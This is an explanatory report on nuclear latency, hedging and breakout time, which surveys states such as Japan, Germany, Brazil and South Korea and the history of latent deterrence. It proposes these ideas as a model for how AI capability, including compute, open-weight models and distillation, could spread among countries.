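# Nuclear latency and threshold states as a model for the spread of AI capability

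## What nuclear latency is and how closeness to a bomb is measured

Nuclear latency is a state's technical capacity to build nuclear weapons it has not built, whether or not it intends to build them. It comes mostly from civilian technology, because the plants that make fuel for power stations can also make the explosive material for a bomb. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. Since the 1940s, more than thirty have owned a plant that could be a first step toward a bomb, and most of them have not built a bomb.

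Scholars of international politics study latency because the capacity to build a weapon may benefit a state, for example by making its enemies more cautious, but may also provoke an attack. The idea may also apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Computing power and freely downloadable AI models are spreading. If they leave every advanced economy a short step from some dangerous level of AI capability, governments will face something like the nuclear situation they have lived with since 1945. Whether the comparison holds depends partly on what "a short step" means in the nuclear case and how it is measured.

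In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2010) asked how quickly a government could develop a nuclear weapon if it chose to, given its existing expertise and technology. He called this the "nuclear latency" question, and much policy depends on the answer. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, requires a state to give ninety days' notice before withdrawing, and whether that is enough depends on what the state could do in that time. Latency also matters for proposals to abolish nuclear weapons, because a disarmed state that could rearm in five days poses a different problem from one that would need five years. Sagan thought the subject was poorly understood because political scientists had neglected the technical details of nuclear fuel, while the engineers who knew those details had neglected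 the politics that can speed up or stall a weapons programme.

### From a civilian industry to a weapon

Having a nuclear power station does not by itself put a country close to a bomb. The country would still have to obtain fissile material (highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium), turn it into a working explosive device (which specialists call weaponisation), and fit the device to a missile or aircraft that could carry it to a target.

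Natural uranium is only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235 (U-235), the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain one by itself. Enrichment raises the share of U-235, usually with gas centrifuges, which spin fast to separate the two isotopes by their tiny difference in mass. A single centrifuge enriches uranium only very slightly, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the usual categories. Low-enriched uranium has less than 20 per cent U-235, and power reactors typically use it at 3 to 5 per cent. Highly enriched uranium has 20 per cent or more, and weapon-grade uranium usually has over 90 per cent.

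A reactor turns some of the uranium-238 in its fuel into plutonium, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel.

Enrichment and reprocessing both have ordinary civilian uses, which makes arms control difficult. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Uranium Enrichment* (2021), a country that has mastered centrifuges can arrange them to produce either reactor fuel or weapon-grade uranium. The center's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018) identifies enrichment and reprocessing as the main risk of a civilian programme. The United States has long allowed and often encouraged the building of reactors abroad while working hard to stop the spread of those two technologies.

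Most specialists regard obtaining fissile material as the hardest part of building a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls it "by far the most difficult" step, and the record he assembles in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) supports him. Countries took about six years on average to show that they could enrich or reprocess at all, and about ten to produce significant quantities. Eighteen countries have tried to develop centrifuge enrichment, and only seven have succeeded. Those seven needed an average of ten years to reach a first demonstration plant and fifteen to reach a large one. The Central Intelligence Agency used similar reasoning in June 1958, when it judged that France, Canada and Sweden were the only countries without the bomb that could have one within five years. It based this judgement on their access to fissile material rather than their general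 industrial strength.

There are exceptions to these averages, and they matter when estimating how quickly a rich country could build a weapon. The United States had made little progress on enrichment or reprocessing when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, yet it had a deliverable weapon by July 1945. Fuhrmann thinks that a highly industrialised state with no enrichment or reprocessing plant might today build a weapon in less than a year if it made the project its top national priority. That estimate is untested, but it is consistent with the averages, because they describe actual programmes and few states have run one with wartime urgency.

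### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Writers on nuclear latency use words such as "latent", "hedging" and "threshold" loosely, often as synonyms. Levite and Dalton (2026) try to separate them in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They place states on a scale that combines a rough estimate of the time a state would need to have a weapon with the purpose behind its programme.

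| Position on the scale | What the state has | Time to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear latency | General technical capacity with no weapons purpose | More than 2 years |
| Nuclear hedging | A weapons option, created on purpose and still reversible | More than 6 months |
| Nuclear threshold | A programme for fissile material, basic weaponisation and means of delivery | 3 to 6 months |
| Device nearly ready | Finished but separate components, with improvised delivery | Weeks |
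| Weapons almost ready | Fissile cores and explosive packages, stored apart from each other and from missiles or aircraft | Hours to days |
| Deliverable weapons | Assembled warheads on missiles or aircraft | None |

Nuclear hedging is deliberately keeping or developing the capacity to build a nuclear weapon so that it remains an option. A threshold state is one that could make its first nuclear device within roughly three to six months of deciding to. Levite and Dalton consider a state past the threshold if it has manufactured the cores and the other components, even if it has never assembled them. Their examples are India and Pakistan in the 1990s, which were each hours or days from an assembled bomb.

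Levite and Dalton reserve "latency" for capacity that a state accumulates unintentionally, as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, while most scholars apply the word to capacity of any kind. Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, define it as the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Joseph Pilat of Los Alamos National Laboratory, summarising a meeting of specialists in October 2014, describes it as possession of many or all of the technologies, facilities, materials and skills that a weapon requires, short of full weaponisation. Pilat writes in *Report of a Workshop on Nuclear Latency* that some of the specialists wanted a precise definition and others found a general one more useful. One participant distinguished latency from hedging by the state's actions, arguing that a hedging state also works on weaponisation, whereas Levite and Dalton distinguish them by the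 state's intentions.

Both usages have drawbacks. To apply the narrow one, an outsider has to know a government's motives, which the government may conceal, change or never have written down. The wide one puts Germany, a partner in the European enrichment consortium URENCO, in the same class as Iran. However, the wide usage is based on things an inspector can count, and those who prefer it do not claim that it settles the question of motive. The participants in Pilat's workshop recognised that an observer can infer nothing about intentions from capacity alone, and that anyone assessing a risk has to look at both.

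The definition of a threshold state has a similar problem. Besides speed, Levite and Dalton require that the state intend to reach the threshold, have a plan for turning its capabilities quickly into weapons, and have some idea of how to use its status for political ends. A country could therefore meet the three-to-six-month deadline but fail the other tests. Japan comes close to this by their account, because they think it could probably build weapons within months but find little public evidence that it has a plan to do so. The three-to-six-month definition is clearer if intention is treated as a separate question.

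### Breakout time

One way to judge how close a state is to a bomb is to watch for revealing acts, especially preparations for a nuclear test. Levite and Dalton find this a poor guide. A state can prepare for a test long before it has a bomb, and it can test a device long before it has an arsenal. In 1977 the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, but South Africa had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not begin to build up weapons or their components until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts but never used them and never acquired a weapon.

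Analysts therefore usually look at capabilities, which in practice means fissile material, because it is a bottleneck and is easier to observe and count than the rest of a programme. The standard measure is breakout time, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons* defines as the time a country with an existing enrichment plant would need to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. To define "enough", analysts use the "significant quantity", a unit from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear sites. It is the approximate amount of material with which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive.

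Most of the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is done by the time it is fit for a power station, which explains much of the alarm about enrichment levels that sound modest. Engineers measure this work in separative work units, a quantity that depends on how much uranium they process and how thoroughly they separate its isotopes. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the Harvard physicist John Holdren calculates that making one kilogram of uranium at 93 per cent U-235 from natural uranium takes about 202 units. Starting from ordinary reactor fuel at 5 per cent takes only 58, because 71 per cent of the work has already been done.

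When uranium reaches 20 per cent U-235, about 90 per cent of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade material is already done, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. At 60 per cent, the level Iran had reached before the strikes of June 2025, Holdren puts the share at 97 per cent and Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts it at 99. The two assumed different final enrichment levels, 93 and 90 per cent respectively, and the result also depends on how much U-235 the operator is willing to leave in the waste.

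The last stretch of enrichment is short because almost all the unwanted material is removed at the beginning, when the enrichment level is still low and the programme still looks civilian. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of U-235. If we assume for simplicity that none of the seven is lost, the operator has to remove about 860 of the other atoms to reach 5 per cent, leaving 140 in all. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 105, reaching 60 per cent about 23 more, and reaching 90 per cent only about 4 more.

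Analysts estimate the time needed by dividing the remaining enrichment work by the capacity of the centrifuges. Goldston, a board member of the arms-control group Council for a Livable World, calculated that one cascade of 175 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges, starting from uranium at 60 per cent, could produce enough material for one weapon every 25 days. If those 25 days are the last hundredth of the work, the same cascade would need nearly seven years to do all of it. The rough figures below scale this estimate by the published shares of the work.

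| Starting material | Share of the work already done | Time left for one such cascade | Source of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.7% U-235) | None | Nearly 7 years | |
| Reactor fuel (5%) | 71% | About 2 years | Holdren |
| 20% U-235 | About 90% | About 8 months | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation |
| 60% U-235 | 99% | 25 days | Goldston |

These times are less precise than they look. Doubling the number of cascades would halve them all. If 97 per cent of the work were already done rather than 99, 3 per cent would remain instead of 1, and on the same scaling the time in the last row would triple. The short times also assume that the state already holds enough material at the given enrichment level; a few grams at 60 per cent would not be enough. A state that tried to hide its work would presumably take longer, though Levite and Dalton, who call this "sneak-out"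 as opposed to breakout, doubt that anyone could calculate how much longer.

### Material is not yet a weapon

Breakout time measures only how long a state needs to get the material ready. The state still has to build a device, and published estimates of how long that takes vary widely. Holdren reports respectable estimates ranging from a month to a year. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts, has written of weeks for a country that can separate plutonium from its spent fuel. A first device may also be too crude or too heavy for the country's missiles.

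Besides material, a warhead and a means of delivery, Levite and Dalton say a nuclear-armed state needs armed forces that can store, protect, move and control the weapons, and a policy for holding the option back and then exercising it quickly. States advance unevenly on these requirements, and a single number for breakout time does not show the differences. One state may have plenty of near-weapon-grade uranium but no warhead that would fit a missile, while another has the missiles and much of the engineering but lacks the uranium. The first would probably have an explosive device sooner, but the second could be quicker to a usable weapon once it had the material.

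The inspectors' mandate is also biased towards material. The IAEA checks whether a state's declarations of nuclear material are correct and complete, but no international body has a standing mandate to assess weaponisation or delivery. Estimates from outside the agency come from people with reasons to overstate or understate how close a state is. Scientists inside a programme may promise more than they can deliver, as Iraqi scientists apparently did to Saddam Hussein. Foreign experts mostly come from countries that already have the bomb, and they may judge by the habits of their own programmes, which can be decades old and far more cautious than a newcomer's. Politicians then exaggerate or downplay the results. Levite and Dalton conclude that practically any assessment of closeness is significantly subjective, even when the assessor is competent and honest.

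### How many states have been latent

Counting latent states is somewhat easier than estimating how long each would need to build a bomb. For *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) worked with research assistants and with nuclear engineers at two American institutions to identify every enrichment and reprocessing plant ever built, from laboratory to commercial scale. They found about 250 sites in 33 countries. By comparison, nine states have nuclear weapons today. Fuhrmann reports that in almost every year of the nuclear age, far more states were able to make nuclear weapons than had made them.

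Other counts are close to this one. The first version of the dataset, by Fuhrmann and Tkach, lists 31 countries between 1939 and 2012, ten of which went on to acquire weapons. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) counts 32 besides the ten that armed. Those ten are today's nine nuclear-armed states and South Africa, which dismantled its arsenal.

The 33 countries were in very different situations, however. According to a review of the book by Sverre Lodgaard of the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, thirteen reached only what Fuhrmann calls partial latency, meaning they could produce fissile material by the gram in a laboratory. Ten reached full latency, meaning they could produce enough for at least one bomb, and the other ten built weapons. The total also includes countries that closed their plants long ago. The number of unarmed states that could have a bomb soon is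 therefore a good deal lower than 33.

Counting plants can also understate how close a country is to a bomb. Belgium ran a reprocessing plant from 1966 to 1974. Fuhrmann thinks Belgium could well have beaten Argentina to a bomb in the early 1980s if both had tried to build one, even though only Argentina had an active programme at the time. A list of working plants leaves out the skills and industry that remain after a plant closes.

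Christopher Ford, a former American official responsible for non-proliferation, argues in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024) that latency is a continuum with no natural starting point, and that it is "ubiquitous". In theory almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a weapon if it really wanted to, so for capable states latency is the default condition of the nuclear era. Ford traces the point back to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. The report accepted that no guard force could stop a country from seizing the nuclear plants on its own soil, and proposed giving other countries similar plants to deter such a seizure. No one can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb either, and Ford adds that rebuilding one would be vastly easier than building the first, because everyone now knows that it is possible.

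Eleven of eighteen attempts at centrifuge enrichment failed, which is hard to reconcile with Ford's claim. Either many of the countries that tried were not "reasonably sophisticated", or they did not want a working plant badly enough, or the task is harder than his phrase suggests. His claim is more defensible for rich industrial states than for others. Ford infers from it that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons now depends less on denying states the equipment and more on influencing what they decide. He still distinguishes between latent states. Germany's share in URENCO worries almost nobody, while Iran's programme worries many people, and he attributes the difference to both how close each country is to a bomb and how it behaves.

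### The vocabulary of AI

The AI counterpart of Sagan's question is how quickly a country without the most capable systems could build or obtain one if it chose to.

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is the bulkiest and most physical ingredient of AI, so it is the natural candidate for an analogue to fissile material in a nuclear programme. Like centrifuges, chips have many harmless uses.

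A developer trains a model by passing enormous quantities of text, images or other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and gradually changing those numbers to improve the model's output. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips and lasts weeks or months. Using the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, but running very many copies at once can take as much or more. A country may therefore have enough compute to use a model, but not on a large scale.

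A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A model can stop being a frontier model within months because others overtake it, even though it can still do everything it could before.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer cannot take it back once others have copied it. Companies that keep their parameters private sell access through their own servers, so they can monitor a customer or cut one off.

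Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer that is behind asks the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently and narrows the gap quickly, but it works only while a stronger model exists and the developer can access its answers.

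## Japan and other states that could build a bomb and have not

Japan is the standard example of a state that could build a nuclear weapon and has not. It is rich and technically advanced, it owns tonnes of plutonium, and its governments have promised since 1967 not to make a bomb. Officially, the plutonium is fuel for power stations. But some Japanese politicians have described the ability to build a weapon as a deterrent, so scholars disagree about whether Japan is deliberately keeping the option of a bomb open or simply has a large nuclear industry.

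### Japan's plutonium

Japan has been able to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel since the 1970s, when it opened a reprocessing plant at Tokai, on the coast north-east of Tokyo. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission defends reprocessing on civilian grounds in its *White Paper on Nuclear Energy*, saying that recycling uranium and plutonium uses resources efficiently and reduces the volume and toxicity of the waste. Power stations burn the recovered plutonium as mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides. Japanese power companies also paid British and French plants to reprocess their spent fuel, and most of the plutonium from those contracts is still in Europe.

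Japan owned about 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium at the end of 2025, 9.9 tonnes in Japan and 34.5 tonnes abroad, according to Japan's Cabinet Office in *The Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026).

| Where the plutonium is | End of 2024 (tonnes) | End of 2025 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Fuel fabrication plant in Japan | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | 0.9 | 2.2 |
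| Britain | 21.7 | 21.7 |
| France | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Total | 44.4 | 44.4 |

Japan neither separated nor used any plutonium that year, so the total did not change. The stock held in Japan grew because 1.3 tonnes arrived from France as MOX fuel for two reactors at the Takahama power station.

Japan reported 8.6 tonnes of civilian plutonium on its own soil at the end of 2024. The IAEA's significant quantity, the rough amount needed for one bomb, is 8 kilograms, so this stock would be enough for more than 1,000 weapons. Over three-quarters of Japan's plutonium is in Britain and France, but that material matters much less for a sudden dash to a bomb because those countries would have to hand it over. Japan's domestic stock is still unusual for a state without nuclear weapons. Nine countries declare their civilian plutonium under a shared arrangement, and the other three without nuclear weapons,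 Germany, Belgium and Switzerland, reported almost none at the end of 2024.

None of this plutonium is ready to go into a weapon. About seven of the 9.9 tonnes are mostly MOX powder, and nearly all the rest is in fuel assemblies. Bomb-makers would have to separate the plutonium from the uranium again and then turn it into metal. The separation is easier than extracting plutonium from highly radioactive spent fuel. Levite and Dalton list making and casting plutonium metal among the few activities with hardly any legitimate civilian use, so this step would be hard to explain as civilian work. Only about two-thirds of the plutonium consists of the isotopes that fission readily, a lower share than weapon designers prefer, but the IAEA applies the same 8-kilogram figure to it.

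### The Rokkasho plant

Japan has no operating reprocessing plant. The Tokai plant is being decommissioned, and its successor, at Rokkasho in Aomori prefecture, is nearly thirty years late. The owner, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, began building it in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. By May 2026 the company had postponed completion 27 times, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), and the deadline was the end of March 2027.

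Trial runs with real spent fuel, which began in 2006, revealed faults in the plant's furnace for sealing radioactive waste in glass. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan adopted much stricter safety rules, and the regulator is still reviewing the plant's detailed design. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, in *Japan's never ending reprocessing saga* (2023), also blames the company's management for the plant's troubles, because most of the company's senior executives come from the power companies and other firms that own it, and they are not necessarily experts in reprocessing.

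Another delay looks likely. Aomori's governor said in the spring that there would "definitely" be one, although the government's chief spokesman said the deadline had not changed. In July an official from the national energy agency told the governor that completion might slip, according to Saitama Shimbun's *青森知事「実現性高い新工程を」* (2026), a news report. The power companies then sent about thirty extra staff to help with the paperwork. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited's *再処理工場のしゅん工に向けた進捗状況* (2026), a progress report published with the minutes of an August meeting, records the company's promise to tell the local authorities promptly if it has to revise the schedule.

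The plant would greatly enlarge Japan's capacity. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the company plans to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of the fiscal year that begins in April 2027, and to reach 3.2 tonnes a year by fiscal 2030. That annual output would be 400 significant quantities.

Japan's stated policy is to hold no plutonium without a specific purpose and to reduce the stock. Rokkasho's planned output makes this difficult, because the operators expect newly separated plutonium to take about four years to reach a power station as fuel. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) projected that the stock would fall to 43.7 tonnes by March 2027 and could then rise to 45 tonnes by March 2029, or later if Rokkasho is delayed again.

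The delays at Rokkasho are weak evidence about how fast Japan could build a bomb. The industrial plant there has to satisfy a civilian safety regulator, and a weapons programme could begin with the plutonium Japan already has.

### What the inspectors can establish

All of Japan's nuclear material is under IAEA safeguards, the declarations, measurements and inspections the agency uses to check that a state is not diverting material to weapons. Japan has also accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. In June 2026 the agency reported that it had found no sign in 2025 of diverted declared material or of undeclared material or activities in Japan, and concluded that all of the country's nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

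This is good evidence about what Japan is doing with its material, but weaker evidence about what it could do later. Safeguards are meant to detect a diversion and cannot physically prevent one, so a government that left the NPT would still have the plutonium.

Plutonium also becomes harder to account for as the quantities grow. In 2025 the operators of Japan's reprocessing plants measured 3.2 kilograms less than their books showed. Japan's Cabinet Office attributes such differences to measurement error or to powder and liquid sticking to the equipment. The shortfall was well below the 8 kilograms counted as enough for one bomb, but the plants processed nothing that year. If Rokkasho separated 3.2 tonnes a year and the measurements were off by only 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 32 kilograms, enough for four bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals.

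The government publishes more than the international guidelines require, but less than it used to. In *Reference Material*, a commentary for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center in Tokyo, Matsukubo complains that the official figures, starting with those for the end of 2022, no longer give details for each facility. They now combine the holdings of Japan Nuclear Fuel with those of the state research agency. Matsukubo expects the data to become even less clear if Rokkasho opens. Inspectors receive separate declarations, so the change mainly affects outside analysts and neighbours who have to decide whether to trust Japan.

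### How long Japan would need

Estimates of the time Japan would need to build a bomb range from under six months to two years. An American assessment in 1999 put it at one year, while Levite and Dalton suggest it would take months.

Japan already has the fissile material, so these estimates are mostly about weaponisation, which outsiders find hardest to judge. They depend heavily on whether Japanese engineers have done any preparatory work and whether the estimate is for a crude test device or a warhead that would fit a missile. Japan already builds large rockets to launch satellites.

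The shortest estimate would make Japan a threshold state under the usual definition of three to six months from a bomb, but the estimates of one or two years would not. Journalists sometimes call Japan "a screwdriver's turn" from a bomb, which Fuhrmann considers an exaggeration. The phrase normally describes a state that has made the parts of a weapon and only has to assemble them, and there is no public evidence that Japan has made any.

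### Whether Japan is hedging

The best documentary evidence that Japan has deliberately kept open the option of building a bomb comes from the late 1960s. In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato announced the three non-nuclear principles, under which Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or allow them into the country. Over the next few years his government secretly examined whether Japan should have nuclear weapons.

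A group of academics wrote a two-part study for the Cabinet's research office, completed in 1968 and 1970. They judged that Japan could make a small number of plutonium bombs, but that a nuclear force would be expensive, isolate the country diplomatically and add little to its security. A 1969 Foreign Ministry policy paper was closer to hedging. It recommended that Japan not acquire nuclear weapons for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make them. Both documents became public only in the 1990s.

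Later politicians have said similar things. Fuhrmann quotes one former defence minister who said Japan's nuclear capacity had "very great defensive deterrent functions" and another who called it "a tacit nuclear deterrent". He also quotes an unnamed defence ministry official who thought Japan would start building nuclear weapons if even a non-nuclear North Korean missile hit the country. These remarks show that people close to Japanese defence policy see a military value in the civilian programme, but not that Japan built or kept the programme for that reason.

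Civilian motives are strong enough to explain most of what Japan has done. Its power companies need somewhere to send their spent fuel and plan to send it to Rokkasho, so they have reason to want a reprocessing plant there even if the government has no interest in a bomb. At the August meeting, Kansai Electric, which runs the Takahama reactors, said that if Rokkasho was late, it would promptly give the local prefecture, Fukui, a workable new plan for its spent fuel.

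The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Veto Players, Nuclear Energy, and Nonproliferation* (2011) that Japan's institutions would obstruct a weapons programme even if a prime minister wanted one. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is necessary to change a policy. Japanese nuclear policy has acquired many of them since the 1950s, including ministries, regulators, private power companies and the governors of the prefectures that host nuclear sites. A prime minister who wanted a bomb would have to win them over or get round them, which would be hard to do quickly or in secret. Rokkasho's history fits this account, since the regulator, the company and the governor have all had a say in a project that the national government strongly supports.

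Hymans's argument is most convincing for peacetime. After an attack or the collapse of the alliance with the United States, a government might be able to pass emergency laws, and many of the veto players might change their minds. His argument is also about what Japan could do politically, which leaves open whether some officials want to keep the option of building a bomb.

Levite and Dalton also note the lack of public evidence for a weapons plan, but this is only weak evidence that no plan exists. The studies of the 1960s stayed secret for more than two decades, and a contingency plan today could stay secret too. A programme to design and test weapon components would be harder to hide because it would need specialised staff, materials and sites. Nobody has reported such a programme.

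On this evidence, Japan is hedging in a weak sense. Its nuclear programme is civilian but has a military by-product that some officials have welcomed and wanted to keep. A claim of stronger hedging would need evidence that the government had shaped the programme around a weapon, for instance by making plutonium metal or sponsoring research on warheads.

### The debate in Japan in 2026

Japan's political taboo against nuclear weapons has weakened. Levite and Dalton reported in July 2026 that the country was reviewing its three non-nuclear principles. That review could change policy significantly without moving Japan closer to building a bomb. The third principle keeps American nuclear weapons out of Japan, and a government could drop it to let American ships or aircraft bring them in while still refusing to make or own any.

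In a three-hour television interview around the end of September, the defence minister, Shinjiro Koizumi, went beyond the remarks about a tacit deterrent, which treated the existing capacity as sufficient. The Washington Times, excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's newsletter *Proliferation News October 1, 2026* (2026), reported that he had again urged an urgent debate on acquiring nuclear weapons because of the growing threat from China. His quoted words are more cautious. He wanted to discuss "the issue of nuclear weapons" and nuclear-powered submarines "without taboos and without excluding options", which is a call for discussion rather than a decision to build anything.

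Nuclear-powered submarines would affect Japan's latency even if they carried no nuclear weapons. Naval reactors run on enriched uranium, and the rules allow a state to withdraw material from normal inspection while it is in non-explosive military use. A Japanese submarine programme could therefore create a stock of enriched uranium that the IAEA could not check in the usual way.

### Germany and the Netherlands

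Germany and the Netherlands enrich uranium on a commercial scale through URENCO, the company they share with Britain. Fuhrmann (2026), in *Does Latent Nuclear Deterrence Really Work?*, groups them with Japan as countries that can make fissile material and could build a bomb quickly. He says few if any foreign observers believe that any of the three is currently running a weapons programme. In his theory, this perception puts them in a good position to gain influence from their capacity.

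Germany and the Netherlands would probably take a different route to a bomb from Japan's, using centrifuges to enrich uranium. Germany declared no separated plutonium at the end of 2024, although its spent fuel contained about 130 tonnes of plutonium. If either government tried to build a bomb, its partners in Urenco, the enrichment company, would have a good chance of noticing. Shared ownership therefore gives the plants a second set of observers besides the IAEA's inspectors. This may help explain why so few people worry about them, though both countries' long membership of NATO probably matters too.

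### Brazil

Brazil's archives contain an official statement of what its nuclear capacity was for, which the public record lacks for most latent states. In a formerly secret 1978 document quoted by Fuhrmann, Brazil's National Security Council stated that nuclear latency "increases the political, economic bargaining power of the country". Other Brazilian documents from the period are similar. These officials expected a benefit broader than deterring an attack, because other governments would take Brazil more seriously in negotiations of all kinds.

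Brazil also dug the two test shafts described earlier. Levite and Dalton presume that they were for a "peaceful nuclear explosion", which the treaty banning nuclear weapons from Latin America explicitly permits. Brazil sealed the site in 1990 without using it. A government can therefore want the capacity for political reasons, come fairly close to a test and still turn back. Foreign analysts in 1978 did not have the council's document, so they had to guess at Brazil's motives, much as analysts of Japan do now.

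### South Korea

Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials now openly want the country to develop "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly mean the capability to build nuclear weapons. This would be hedging, as the term is used in this report.

South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but no commercial enrichment or reprocessing plant. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States requires American consent to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material. Japan's agreement gives consent in advance for reprocessing at agreed plants, so Japan is much closer to a bomb than South Korea, though both are American allies with comparable nuclear industries. The gap may narrow, because in November 2025 Washington and Seoul announced that the United States would support a process leading to civilian enrichment and reprocessing in South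 Korea. South Korea also wants nuclear-powered submarines, as does Australia, according to a paper by Jamie Kwong excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 15, 2026* (2026).

### Finland

In June 2026 Finland's parliament amended its nuclear energy law to remove a categorical ban on nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton mention this among signs that more states are considering nuclear options, but the amendment did not make Finland more able to build a bomb. Finland has nuclear power stations but no enrichment or reprocessing plant.

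Finland's next step suggests that it is more interested in an ally's weapons than in its own. In September it joined France's Forward Nuclear Deterrence Initiative, through which France is extending the reach of its nuclear forces in cooperation with other European countries. France had announced the initiative in March, partly in response to President Trump's doubts about the American commitment to Europe. A change in the law can be an early sign of a weapons programme, or of a government's wish to host, transport or help plan for another country's weapons.

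### What these states share and where they differ

All six countries belong to the NPT and accept IAEA inspections. All except Brazil also have a treaty alliance with the United States, which gives them protection they would put at risk by building a bomb. An ally can sometimes use its nuclear capacity to bargain for more protection, but only if it stops short of building a weapon.

These states differ most in their physical means of building a bomb. Japan has a large stock of separated plutonium but currently has no plant producing more. Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil have working enrichment plants. South Korea has the industry and engineers but would have to build a source of fissile material. Finland would too, with a much smaller industry.

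The six states' interest in nuclear weapons does not match their ability to build them. South Korean politicians are campaigning for a capacity that the Netherlands has had for decades without arousing much concern, and Finland, which has no means of making a bomb, changed its law. Japan is the only one of the six with both tonnes of fissile material at home and a serving defence minister who wants a debate about nuclear weapons. Levite and Dalton connect the recent changes in South Korea and Finland with a fear among American allies that the United States will abandon its security commitments. A count of plants and plutonium alone would have missed these changes, and that fear can grow much faster than a country can build an enrichment plant.

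## The case that latency protects a state

Some officials in Japan and Brazil saw value in being able to build a bomb, though their countries had not built one. Scholars call this strategy latent deterrence, which means discouraging an adversary with the prospect of building a weapon rather than with one already held. Fuhrmann begins *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* with an unusually open example. In March 1977 General Ivan Kukoč, a senior Yugoslav commander, warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and that whether it started making a bomb depended "least of all on Yugoslavia". At the time Yugoslavia had some reactors and a small reprocessing facility outside Belgrade.

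Much of the evidence for latent deterrence doesn't show that latency prevented an attack. Nobody attacked Yugoslavia, for example, but perhaps nobody was planning to. The idea is older than the evidence and began as a proposal for preventing a nuclear arms race.

### From shared plants to virtual arsenals

In March 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its officials knew the monopoly would not last. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium, its fissile material and the plants that produce it.

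Guards could not protect a plant from its host country, so Barnard and colleagues wanted the authority's charter to balance the distribution of plants among nations. All the important American plants were in the United States, so other governments could only trust American intentions or start secret programmes. If those governments had plants on their own territory, they could respond to an American seizure by seizing theirs, and no country would gain much by seizing plants first. The consultants also wanted the authority to keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. A government that seized a plant would then reveal its intentions before it had a weapon, giving the others time to respond.

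This arrangement would protect a country from someone else's bomb, but much less from an ordinary invasion, because the invader would not need a bomb and might capture the plants. The United States proposed a version of the arrangement to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, which was never adopted.

Ford's *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010) follows the idea through the Cold War. The strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country able to expand its forces quickly could sign arms-control treaties more safely, because it could make cheating unprofitable. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell used similar reasoning to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons. Earlier disarmament plans had seemed to need a world government to enforce them, but Schell proposed to rely on deterrence. States would dismantle their weapons but stay in a defined state of readiness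 to rebuild them. A country that broke the agreement and rearmed would soon face others that had also rearmed, because they would still know how to build the weapons. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," Schell wrote. Aggression could still end in nuclear war, but an accident or a false alarm would be much less likely to start one, because no country would have a weapon ready to fire.

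Critics soon questioned how quickly a disarmed country could rearm. In October 1984 a reader wrote to The New York Review of Books that Schell hoped it would take about a month. The British scientist Solly Zuckerman, who had reviewed the book there, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons. The time needed depends on what the country keeps, and Schell's treaty would have allowed "considerable preparations". Some in the peace movement objected instead that the plan kept too much of the old system. McFarlane (1984), in a review that shares the book's title, *The Abolition*, criticized it for continuing the policy of deterrence.

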